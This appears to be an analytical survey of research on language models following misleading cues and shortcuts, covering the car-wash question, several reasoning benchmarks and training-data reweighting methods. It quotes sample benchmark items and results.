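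Questions phrased like riddles nearly always have a trick. As with other usual answers, expecting one is reasonable only when the input leaves the answer open, and here "Monday" settles it. A few altered items are less clear. One describes something with a mouth, ears and a body, and the answer key lists only "a person", though a dog would also fit. The models also answered without extended reasoning, so they might do better in normal use.

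*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains five questions for each of 20 kinds of trap. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for troubleshooting steps or call the provider. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini each scored 39.7%, the lowest of the eight models tested. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3%. Models averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement, one of the two hardest kinds, and GPT-4o scored 0% on them.

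Extended thinking raised scores by about three points overall, but the effect varied by model and category. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 33 points on questions about social intent and lowered GPT-5.4's by 27 points on questions about everyday physics. With five questions per category, each question is worth 20 points, so much of this variation could be chance.

BrainBench has no human scores. It also has no versions of the questions without the trap, so a model could do well by learning to reject the obvious answer, the same tendency that hurt performance on the altered riddles.

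### Planted shortcuts

Researchers usually cannot search the training data of commercial models, so they have to infer which association caused an error. They can avoid this problem by training their own model on data with a planted shortcut, a signal that agrees with the right answer throughout training but not in the test. If the model's wrong answers match the signal, the model must have learned to use it.

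In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with small transformers that evaluated expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model could access the full record of its work, while a second, which the team calls recursive, could access only its current subproblem. The team planted the signals in the parts of the record that the recursive model could not access. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equaled the final answer during training, so copying it was enough to answer correctly.

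| Planted signal | Full record, signal intact (%) | Full record, signal broken (%) | Answers matching the broken signal (%) | Recursive model, signal broken (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Value returned deep in the calculation | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Hidden intermediate value | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Combination of distant values | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Combination of values near the answer | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
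| Combination weighted by position | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Even or odd position of the answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

On an ordinary test, the first model would have scored nearly perfectly in every case. The recursive model's scores show that the new problems were not much harder in themselves, and the fourth column shows that most of the first model's errors came from the planted signal.

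Yang and colleagues explain the result with the principle of minimum description length, which says that a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits the data. Suppose the task is to accept strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. If the training strings have at most four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits all the training data and can be shorter than a rule that counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. The theory assumes that the learner always finds the shortest rule, which real training only approximates.

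Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, planted a shortcut in a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Before each training question, they placed a passage that gave plenty of information about the right answer without identifying it as the answer. The fine-tuned model then scored close to 100% when the passage concerned the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage concerned a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% whether or not the test questions included them, so learning the shortcut had made the model much worse at answering without it.

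This model reasoned partly in "latent tokens", internal vectors that it does not turn into words. Zhang and colleagues argue that latent tokens encourage shortcuts. They point out that 20% of errors followed the misleading passage after the first pass through the data, which used ordinary written reasoning, compared with nearly 100% from the second pass on. But the later passes also gave the model more practice with the shortcut, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of latent tokens.

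In a related test, researchers changed a set of multiple-choice questions so that option C was correct in about 75% of the training examples. On a balanced test, C made up about 70% of the wrong answers from a model trained on the changed questions, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the originals. A model can therefore learn a signal that isn't perfectly reliable. These experiments show that models use a shortcut when the training data contain one, but they cannot show which shortcuts a commercial model has learned.

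### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, but the person should drive because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

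People usually walk 50 meters, and the requirement that overrides this habit is so obvious that nobody states it.

Li and colleagues point out that even a right answer is weak evidence of understanding. A model may recommend driving to the car wash because the car must be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To tell these apart, they also ask about a case where the car isn't needed, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that based its answer on the need for the car will now recommend walking, while one that learned the safe answer will still recommend driving.

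Let pA be the probability that a model chooses "drive" when the requirement applies, and pR the probability that it does so when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = pA − pR

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two versions, where "walk" is the right answer to the second:

balanced accuracy = [pA + (1 − pR)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

| How the model answers | Accuracy on the trick question (pA) | pR | S | Balanced accuracy |
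|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always "walk" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| "Drive" only if the car is needed | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

A model that always answers "drive" gets a perfect score on the trick question but a selectivity of zero. The relative hallucination rate in the work on overshadowing is a similar measure, but it is a ratio of two probabilities rather than a difference.

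A model can make two kinds of error here. It can miss a requirement that applies, with probability 1 − pA, or act on one that is absent, with probability pR. Subtracting balanced accuracy from pA gives

pA − balanced accuracy = [pR − (1 − pA)] / 2.

Accuracy on trick questions alone is therefore too flattering whenever a model acts on absent requirements more often than it misses real ones.

### Changing the distance

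Li and colleagues first studied the car-wash question in seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. For each prompt, they calculated a score, log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

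The car-wash score fell with distance, much as the coffee-shop score did. If the requirement had determined the answer, the car-wash score would have been flat and below zero at every distance.

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee shop, first distance favoring "drive" | Car wash, first distance favoring "drive" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
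| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need for the car lowered the preference for walking by 2.0 to 10.1 points on average, depending on the model. In six models, this was not enough to overcome that preference at short distances. Qwen3-32B, for example, favored walking to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometers. As in the latent-key account of overshadowing, the need for the car had an effect, but a stronger association outweighed it.

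Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered the original question correctly. Its curve had the same shape as the others, but its initial preference for walking was weak, so a small push the other way was enough to overcome it. Two other scenarios, filling the tank at a nearby gas station and replacing a flat tire, gave similar curves.

The size of a shift can also make a model look as if it follows a rule. When the team varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service needed, five of six models chose correctly at every price, but their scores still rose and fell with the price. These measurements cover only each model's immediate preference between two words, and written reasoning before the answer might have changed the result.

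### Five hundred everyday decisions

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Each scenario combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement of one of five types:

- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the method has to be able to do the job, and nobody can carry a sofa home on foot.
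- Validity: a precondition has to hold, so a car with a flat tire is no way to get anywhere.
- Scope: the business has to offer the service, and a gas station may not repair tires.
- Procedure: a step or opening time matters, for example when the store is closed.

Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic scenarios in which a requirement applied, from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. They averaged 61.5% when the requirement was presence and 81.7% to 93.3% for the other types of requirement. In 19 scenarios written with three versions of the same cue, accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

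GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that answered the car-wash question correctly in the earlier experiment, but it scored just 31.7% on presence, so one well-known question is a poor basis for judging a model.

HOB also includes scenarios rewritten to remove the requirement, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these than on the basic ones. This suggested that some models were simply choosing the cautious option. But the rewrites changed much more than the requirement, so the team built a stricter test.

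### One hundred minimal pairs

CORE-100 consists of 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ in one small detail. For example, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the need for a vehicle. In July 2026, Li and colleagues asked ten models to choose between two options, seven times per version. In the table, pA and pR refer to the option that satisfies the requirement, whether or not it involves driving. The last column gives pA for only the 16 presence scenarios.

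| Model | pA | pR | S | pA, presence only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
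| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models acted on requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it would have ranked first on a test of only trick questions. But it came fourth in selectivity because it usually chose the cautious option in 19 scenarios where nothing called for caution.

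Some of these models had therefore only replaced the shortcut that the car-wash question exposed, "it's close, so walk", with another, "choose the option that covers every requirement". The study does not show where the second shortcut came from. The viral question may have entered some models' training data, and training that rewards caution could also produce this shortcut.

Walking to the car wash to wash a car is a worse error than driving there for a gift card, because the walker cannot wash the car, while the driver still gets the gift card. But human raters still preferred one option over the other. They could answer that both were acceptable, and the team kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters preferred the same option.

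Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than people, but the margin was too small to count as a real difference. The human figure also somewhat overstates how selective people are, because the team used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

GPT-5.4's results are a real example of the averaging problem. It chose the right option in only 47% of the presence scenarios but was perfect on the four other types of requirement. Because presence scenarios make up 16% of the test, these failures lowered its overall pA by only eight points, to 0.92. Four of the ten models scored 0.96 or more on presence, which shows that the presence scenarios are solvable, though 16 scenarios are too few for precise comparisons.

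### Prompts that seem to help

If a model overlooks a requirement, an obvious remedy is to tell it to look for one. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, telling the models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources.

Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity: breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.04. Six of the other estimates were negative. For GPT-5.4, listing the necessary conditions left pA almost unchanged but raised pR by 0.05, so the model became more cautious without becoming better at detecting real requirements.

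On HOB, the same instruction raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%, and that of Llama 4 Scout from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama's gain came entirely from prompts without a requirement, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. Its score on prompts with a requirement, which the instruction was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds. HOB and CORE-100 differ in format, scoring and how the team built the pairs, so it is unclear why GPT-5.4 improved on HOB but not on CORE-100.

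Testing only trick questions would have missed the harm done by a fourth instruction, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable and then check whether its answer would still work. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's pA stayed the same, but its pR rose by 0.31 and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53.

The team tested only one wording of each instruction and did not vary how long the models could reason. Other prompts or longer reasoning might improve the results.

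### Newer models and impossible tasks

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. Its SaliTrap benchmark contains 1,145 requests for impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 meters under water. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and does not go on to plan the task.

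Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 44.5%, and GPT-5.4 at 41.2%. The other eight models scored below 30%, with the lowest at 8.8%. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers.

These rates are much lower than those on CORE-100, partly because Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote requests and kept those that a strong model failed. The scores therefore do not measure how often such errors happen in everyday use. Developers have also released stronger models since April.

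Many models mentioned the problem but carried on with the task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its responses. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct, which suggests that the models could supply the fact but did not act on it. Because the test covered only cases where the model had already mentioned the problem, it is weaker evidence about the responses that never mentioned it, which made up 31% of the total even for Claude Opus 4.7.

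Warnings and instructions to check feasibility raised the scores of the two models the team tried them on. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that rejected everything with a plausible reason would do very well. Because the test has no matching set of possible requests, we can't tell whether the instructions improved the models' judgment or made them more likely to reject any request.

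### What a sound test requires

The two versions of a question should differ only in the fact that decides the answer. The two versions differ in length by an average of 0.25 words in CORE-100, compared with 10.2 words in HOB. Only 4 of the 100 HOB pairs that Li and colleagues checked met the standard they set for CORE-100. They also tested whether adding any clause, even an irrelevant one, would change the answers. A clause about the color of a couch had almost no effect, while a clause stating that the couch was too heavy to carry helped the models that tended to miss requirements. Compared with the color clause, it raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points.

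People should agree on the right answer to both versions before anyone tests a model on them. Li and colleagues started with 141 scenarios and kept 100. They dropped one because many jewelry stores do replace watch batteries, so the supposed requirement was doubtful. The ant puzzle in *Phantom Recall* might have failed such a check.

A low score can also mean that the task is too hard, so researchers need a comparison in which the misleading association is absent, like the recursive model that had no access to the planted signal. They should also record how many wrong answers match the usual answer, as in the studies of altered pictures.

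The grading needs as much care as the questions. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses whose correct grades they already knew. When the instructions described the requirement being tested, GPT-5.4 enforced it even in versions where it did not apply, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the response, it made no errors.

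Published questions become less useful as tests when models learn the answers. Paired questions offer some protection, since a model that has memorized the answer "drive" will fail the version about the gift card, but a model can memorize both versions once they are public. New questions are safer, and researchers should choose the full set before testing so that they cannot drop questions with inconvenient results. Li and colleagues did this by recording a digital fingerprint of each batch of scenarios before any model answered it.

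To measure how often a model will fail its users, researchers need a sample of real requests rather than a set of difficult questions, however well built. The sample must include enough atypical cases to score them separately.

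## Reweighting and rebalancing the training data

Ordinary training weights every sequence equally, so the ten sequences with the rare token r in the earlier example have little influence next to the other 990. An obvious remedy is to give them more weight. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, translation systems and language models, but the results have been less consistent than one would expect from the arithmetic.

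### Four ways to rebalance

Reweighting, which statisticians call importance weighting, multiplies the loss of each example by a weight. The usual weight is the inverse of the frequency:

weighted loss = average of [loss / p(g)]

Here g is the group a training example belongs to, and p(g) is that group's share of the training data. In the example, the two groups are the sequences with r and those without it, so a rare sequence gets 99 times the weight of a common one. Each group then makes up half of the total weight.

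A model that ignores r now minimizes its loss by giving A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Its weighted average loss is then 0.693 nats, up from 0.056. Learning to use r would remove all of this loss, a reduction about 12 times as large as before. But until the model learns to use r, it gives A a probability of only 0.5 in the 990 cases where A is right, and the loss on each of those cases rises from 0.01 to 0.693 nats.

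Resampling draws the rare sequences 99 times as often instead of multiplying their loss. The average gradient is the same, but the model trains on the same ten sequences repeatedly. Subsampling discards common sequences until the groups are equal in size. Ignoring r again gives a loss of 0.693 nats, but only 20 of the 1,000 sequences are left.

The fourth method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

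minimize max L(g), where L(g) is the average loss on group g.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed a practical algorithm for this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It keeps a weight q(g) for each group, multiplies it by exp(η L(g)) at every step, and rescales the weights to add up to one. If the loss is 0.01 on the common group and 4.6 on the rare one, and η is 0.1, one update multiplies the ratio of the rare group's weight to the common group's by about 1.6. The weights therefore depend on the model's loss on each group, not on the group's size. For simple models with convex losses, some set of fixed weights would give the same solution. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex case in which no fixed weights give the same solution.

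### Why the weights can stop mattering

A large network can often fit every training example, including the rare ones, by memorizing them. Weighting the examples then has much less effect, as logistic regression illustrates. This simple classifier multiplies each input feature by a learned parameter, adds the results, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive if the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary and grows as the example gets farther from the boundary on that side.

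If some boundary classifies all the training examples correctly, the data are called separable. The model can then keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, which makes every m larger without limit. For large m, the loss is close to e^(−m). With a weight of 99 it becomes

99 e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6)),

because ln 99 is about 4.6. The weight has the same effect as reducing m by 4.6. That matters a great deal when m is 3 and hardly at all when m is 500. In the long run, the boundary approaches the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples (the maximum-margin boundary), and it does so for any positive weights.

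Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended this result to weights that change during training and settle at positive values, which can include those of group DRO. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) They also proved a version for linear regression models with more parameters than training examples. Each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, only one point reachable by such steps fits all the data, so the weights can affect the path of training but not the final parameters.

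Zhai and colleagues compared ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. All three methods ended with the same parameters. The researchers also proved that, for very wide neural networks trained to predict numerical values, the difference between the reweighting methods and ordinary training shrinks toward zero as the width grows.

Regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters, can prevent this only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data. If the training loss can still fall below a small value ε, the regularized model's predictions differ from those of an ordinarily trained model by at most an amount proportional to √ε. In the experiment with six digits, the three methods reached the same parameters under a weak penalty but different ones under a penalty 100 times stronger.

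Another option is to replace the loss e^(−m) with 1/m^α, so that a weight of 99 has the same effect as dividing m by 99^(1/α). The weight still matters when m is large because it scales m instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. Zhai and colleagues also recommend collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model.

The theory assumes long training and either a linear model or an extremely wide network. It does not describe language model pretraining well, because the same context can have several continuations, so the loss cannot reach zero. It is more relevant to fine-tuning, where a large model may see a small dataset many times. Weights can also affect how quickly a model learns even when they do not affect the final result, which is consistent with the finding by Kunstner and colleagues that giving rare classes more weight helped SGD.

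### Tests on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets with known spurious correlations. They divided each dataset into groups by the correct label and the misleading attribute.

- Waterbirds contains 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 show blond men.
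- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. Of 206,175 training pairs, 1,521 contain a negation although the first sentence implies the second.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, for new examples.

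| Training method | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, full training | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, full training | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

After full training, every model classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in its worst group. This left group DRO almost nothing to correct, and it helped only on Waterbirds. Early stopping kept the models from memorizing the rare examples, so improving accuracy on one group meant lowering it on another. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare groups. Group DRO did better on them but lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

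A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image datasets. It raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, but ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21.3% and 37.8%. Regularization alone makes performance on rare groups worse, much as stronger weight decay did for rare tokens in Pinto and colleagues' experiments.

In a separate comparison with more tuning, the team also tried drawing examples from each group equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, close to the results of group DRO. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

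About 7% of the training pairs in MultiNLI contain one of the negation words, but they make up three of the six groups, so sampling the groups equally raises their share to half. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can stop adding weight to a group once the model does well on it.

### Larger models and smaller datasets

If memorization makes weights ineffective, reweighting should work less well in larger models. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues confirmed this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) by training networks of different widths on CelebA with inverse-frequency weights. Worst-group error was 25.6% in the smallest network and over 60% in networks wide enough to fit all the training data, although the wider networks had lower average error.

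They explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize. Suppose a spurious correlation between background and label holds in 900 of 1,000 training images. A model that relies on the background must memorize the 100 exceptions. If the bird is hard to see in 200 of the images, a model that relies on the bird must memorize those 200. Training tends to favor solutions with smaller parameters, and memorizing fewer examples keeps the parameters smaller, so the model learns to rely on the background.

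Subsampling changes these counts, but reweighting does not. With 100 images of each kind, a model that relies on the background must still memorize 100 images, while a model that relies on the bird now has to memorize only 40. Subsampling also removes some of the examples nearest the boundary, so it can move a maximum-margin boundary that reweighting would leave in place.

On CelebA, the team kept only 3.4% of the training data, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The subset was enough for networks that had to make only one yes-or-no decision about each face. A language model has to learn a huge number of facts, so discarding 97% of its text would do far more harm.

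In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The last column shows how much average worst-group accuracy fell when they allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping.

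| Method | Average of four datasets (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Loss without regularization (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 73.5 | 67.6 | 9.4 |
| Sampling groups equally | 78.4 | 69.6 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8 | 68.9 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 78.0 | 10.3 |

Subsampling barely depended on regularization, as the theory predicts. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 33 for equal sampling and 39 for group DRO. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic when a spurious correlation affects only a small part of the data.

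Ordinary training also did much better here than in the 2019 study, with 79.7% on CelebA and 85.5% on Waterbirds. Idrissi and colleagues tuned more settings, including the learning rate and batch size, and chose the values that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, all four methods lost 10 to 17 points, so knowing the groups mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

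### Weighting tokens in translation and masked language models

These methods assign weights to whole examples, but a sentence mixes common and rare tokens. In a sequence model, developers can give each token its own weight:

loss = −Σ w(yᵢ) log P(yᵢ | input, earlier tokens)

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Token-level Adaptive Training for Neural Machine Translation*, used such weights because translation systems produce too few rare words. The rarest 30% of the vocabulary made up 1.47% of the tokens in human translations from Chinese to English but only 0.48% in a standard model's output. In one sentence, the model translated the Chinese for "coalmines" as "mines", which was about 27 times more common in the training data.

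Existing weighting schemes that reduced the weight of common tokens lowered overall quality. Gu and colleagues therefore gave every token a weight of at least 1 and used one of two formulas to add to it:

w = 1 + A e^(−Tc)

w = 1 + A c² e^(−Tc)

Here c is the token's count divided by the median count, and A and T are settings. The first formula gives the rarest tokens the most weight. The second gives the most weight to moderately rare tokens and falls back toward 1 for the rarest, which are often errors in the data. The largest weight was only about 2.7, and the team applied the weights only after training a model normally.

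Translation quality, measured in BLEU (a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations), rose by 0.88 points for Chinese to English, 0.62 for English to Romanian and 0.39 for English to German. On the third of sentences with the most rare tokens, the gains were 1.68, 1.02 and 0.52, and translations of sentences with mostly common tokens did not get worse. Showing the model whole sentences with many rare tokens three times as often worked less well. For Chinese to English, it raised the score on those sentences by 0.87 points but lowered it by 1.11 points on sentences with common words.

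Masked language models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden tokens, so a developer can emphasize rare tokens by hiding them more often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Sampling for Masked Language Modeling*, chose which tokens to hide with weights of

w = max(frequency, 10)^(−0.5).

A token that occurred 100 times in the corpus was ten times as likely to be hidden as one in the same sentence that occurred 10,000 times. A second version used e^(loss/0.2), so it more often hid tokens that the model currently predicted badly.

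BERT scored 56.7 on tests that compare its judgments of sentence similarity with people's. Further training with ordinary random masking raised the score to 57.7, while frequency weights raised it to 59.2 and loss-based weights to 63.2. The loss-based version scored 83.2 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 82.3 after ordinary further training. But training took 20 hours instead of 11, and none of these tests measured whether the model understood rare words better.

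### Weighting tokens in recommendation systems

Generative recommenders predict the next product a customer will choose as a short series of tokens, much as a language model predicts words. They tend to recommend popular products too often. Chiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token Training*, used weights based on the "effective number" of occurrences, which assumes that each repetition of a token adds less information than the one before:

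Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), with weight proportional to 1/Eₙ

With the paper's setting of β = 0.99, a token seen once has an effective number of 1, a token seen 100 times has 63, and no token can exceed 100. The rarest token therefore gets at most 100 times the weight of the most common one. Plain inverse frequency would give a token seen once 10,000 times the weight of a token seen 10,000 times.

The full method also gives more weight to the first tokens of a product's code, which narrow down the choice most. Training starts with this weighting and the standard loss, then shifts gradually toward the frequency weights. Switching too early worsened the results, which fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a model should learn common tokens first.

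The method put the right product in its top five about 6% more often, on average across four datasets, than the same recommender trained normally. The absolute gains are small. On Yelp, a dataset of business reviews, the rate rose from 2.40% to 2.64%. Rare products gained most, but popular ones improved too. Frequency weights account for only part of the Yelp gain. Weighting the first tokens alone raised the rate to 2.51%, adding frequency weights raised it to 2.53%, and better scheduling of the different losses accounted for the rest. The method adds almost no computation to training, since developers can calculate the weights in advance.

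### Lowering the probability of the popular answer

Reweighting gives the right answer more influence, but a popular wrong answer may still be more probable. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to lower the probability of the wrong answer at the same time. The problem they address is essentially the overshadowing described earlier.

The method first has the model answer many questions of the same type and records the wrong answers it gives most often. It then pairs each correct answer with five of these and trains on

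loss = −log σ(β [d(true) − d(false)]) + λ × next-token loss.

Here d is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are settings. The first part, direct preference optimization (DPO), rewards the model for making the true answer more likely relative to the false one. The second part is the standard loss on the correct statement.

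The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects.

| Model | Before (%) | Next-token loss only (%) | DPO only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 | 30.0 | 9.7 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 38.5 | 13.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7 | 13.4 | 15.7 | 50.2 |

DPO alone lowered accuracy in all three models. Its loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the true and false answers, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the false one's likelihood falls further. The next-token loss prevents this by keeping the true answer likely. Combining the two losses worked best in every case, and raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 19.4% to 63.4%.

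The models trained on PopQA's own questions, repeated three times, so these results are limited evidence about rare facts in general. The scores show that the models learned those answers more efficiently, but not that they became less likely to default to popular answers elsewhere. The name is also somewhat misleading because the team applied the method to models that had already finished their original training.

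Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in the model's other abilities, but Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school mathematics. Its score on harder mathematics rose from 14.5% to 17.2%. Conventional fine-tuning did far more damage, reducing the school mathematics score to 0.5%.

### Rare does not mean important

Frequency is easy to count, but it does not identify the cases that matter. Weighting rare tokens more heavily would give extra weight to asafoetida but would barely affect the earlier case of orange juice on cereal, because the words in it are common.

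Weighting rare tokens more heavily can fail to emphasize even the sequences that contain r. The weights apply to the token being predicted, which in these sequences is B, so if B is common elsewhere in the data, it gets no extra weight. The extra weight does apply when r is the next token, but that teaches the model when to write r rather than how to predict B from it.

Weighting examples by group avoids this problem, but someone has to know the misleading association and label each example's group. That is feasible for birds on two backgrounds, but not for all the associations in a language model's training data. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that someone has defined.

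One alternative is to infer the groups from the model's mistakes. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, treats its errors as the examples where a shortcut fails, and repeats those examples in a second round of training. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1%, barely above ordinary training at 73.5%. Sampling each class equally often, which also needs no group labels for training, achieved 76.2%. Both methods still needed a validation set with group labels to choose the settings.

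### Weighting rare examples also amplifies noise

A rare example may be a mistake. If one of the ten sequences with r has the wrong next token, that sequence makes up 0.1% of the ordinary loss but 5% of the loss after reweighting.

Networks can learn from a few rare examples even without extra weight. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a meaningless pattern to a few training images of one class, such as the digit zero. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often it clearly raised the predicted probability of that class. With some patterns, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough for a marked effect. The networks learned random noise spread over the whole image more easily than small marks.

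Accuracy on normal test images hardly changed, but fell when the images contained the pattern. Penalizing large parameters and adding random noise to the training images both reduced the effect, while limiting the size of the gradients did not. Yang and colleagues did not test reweighting, but multiplying the influence of rare examples would probably strengthen such correlations.

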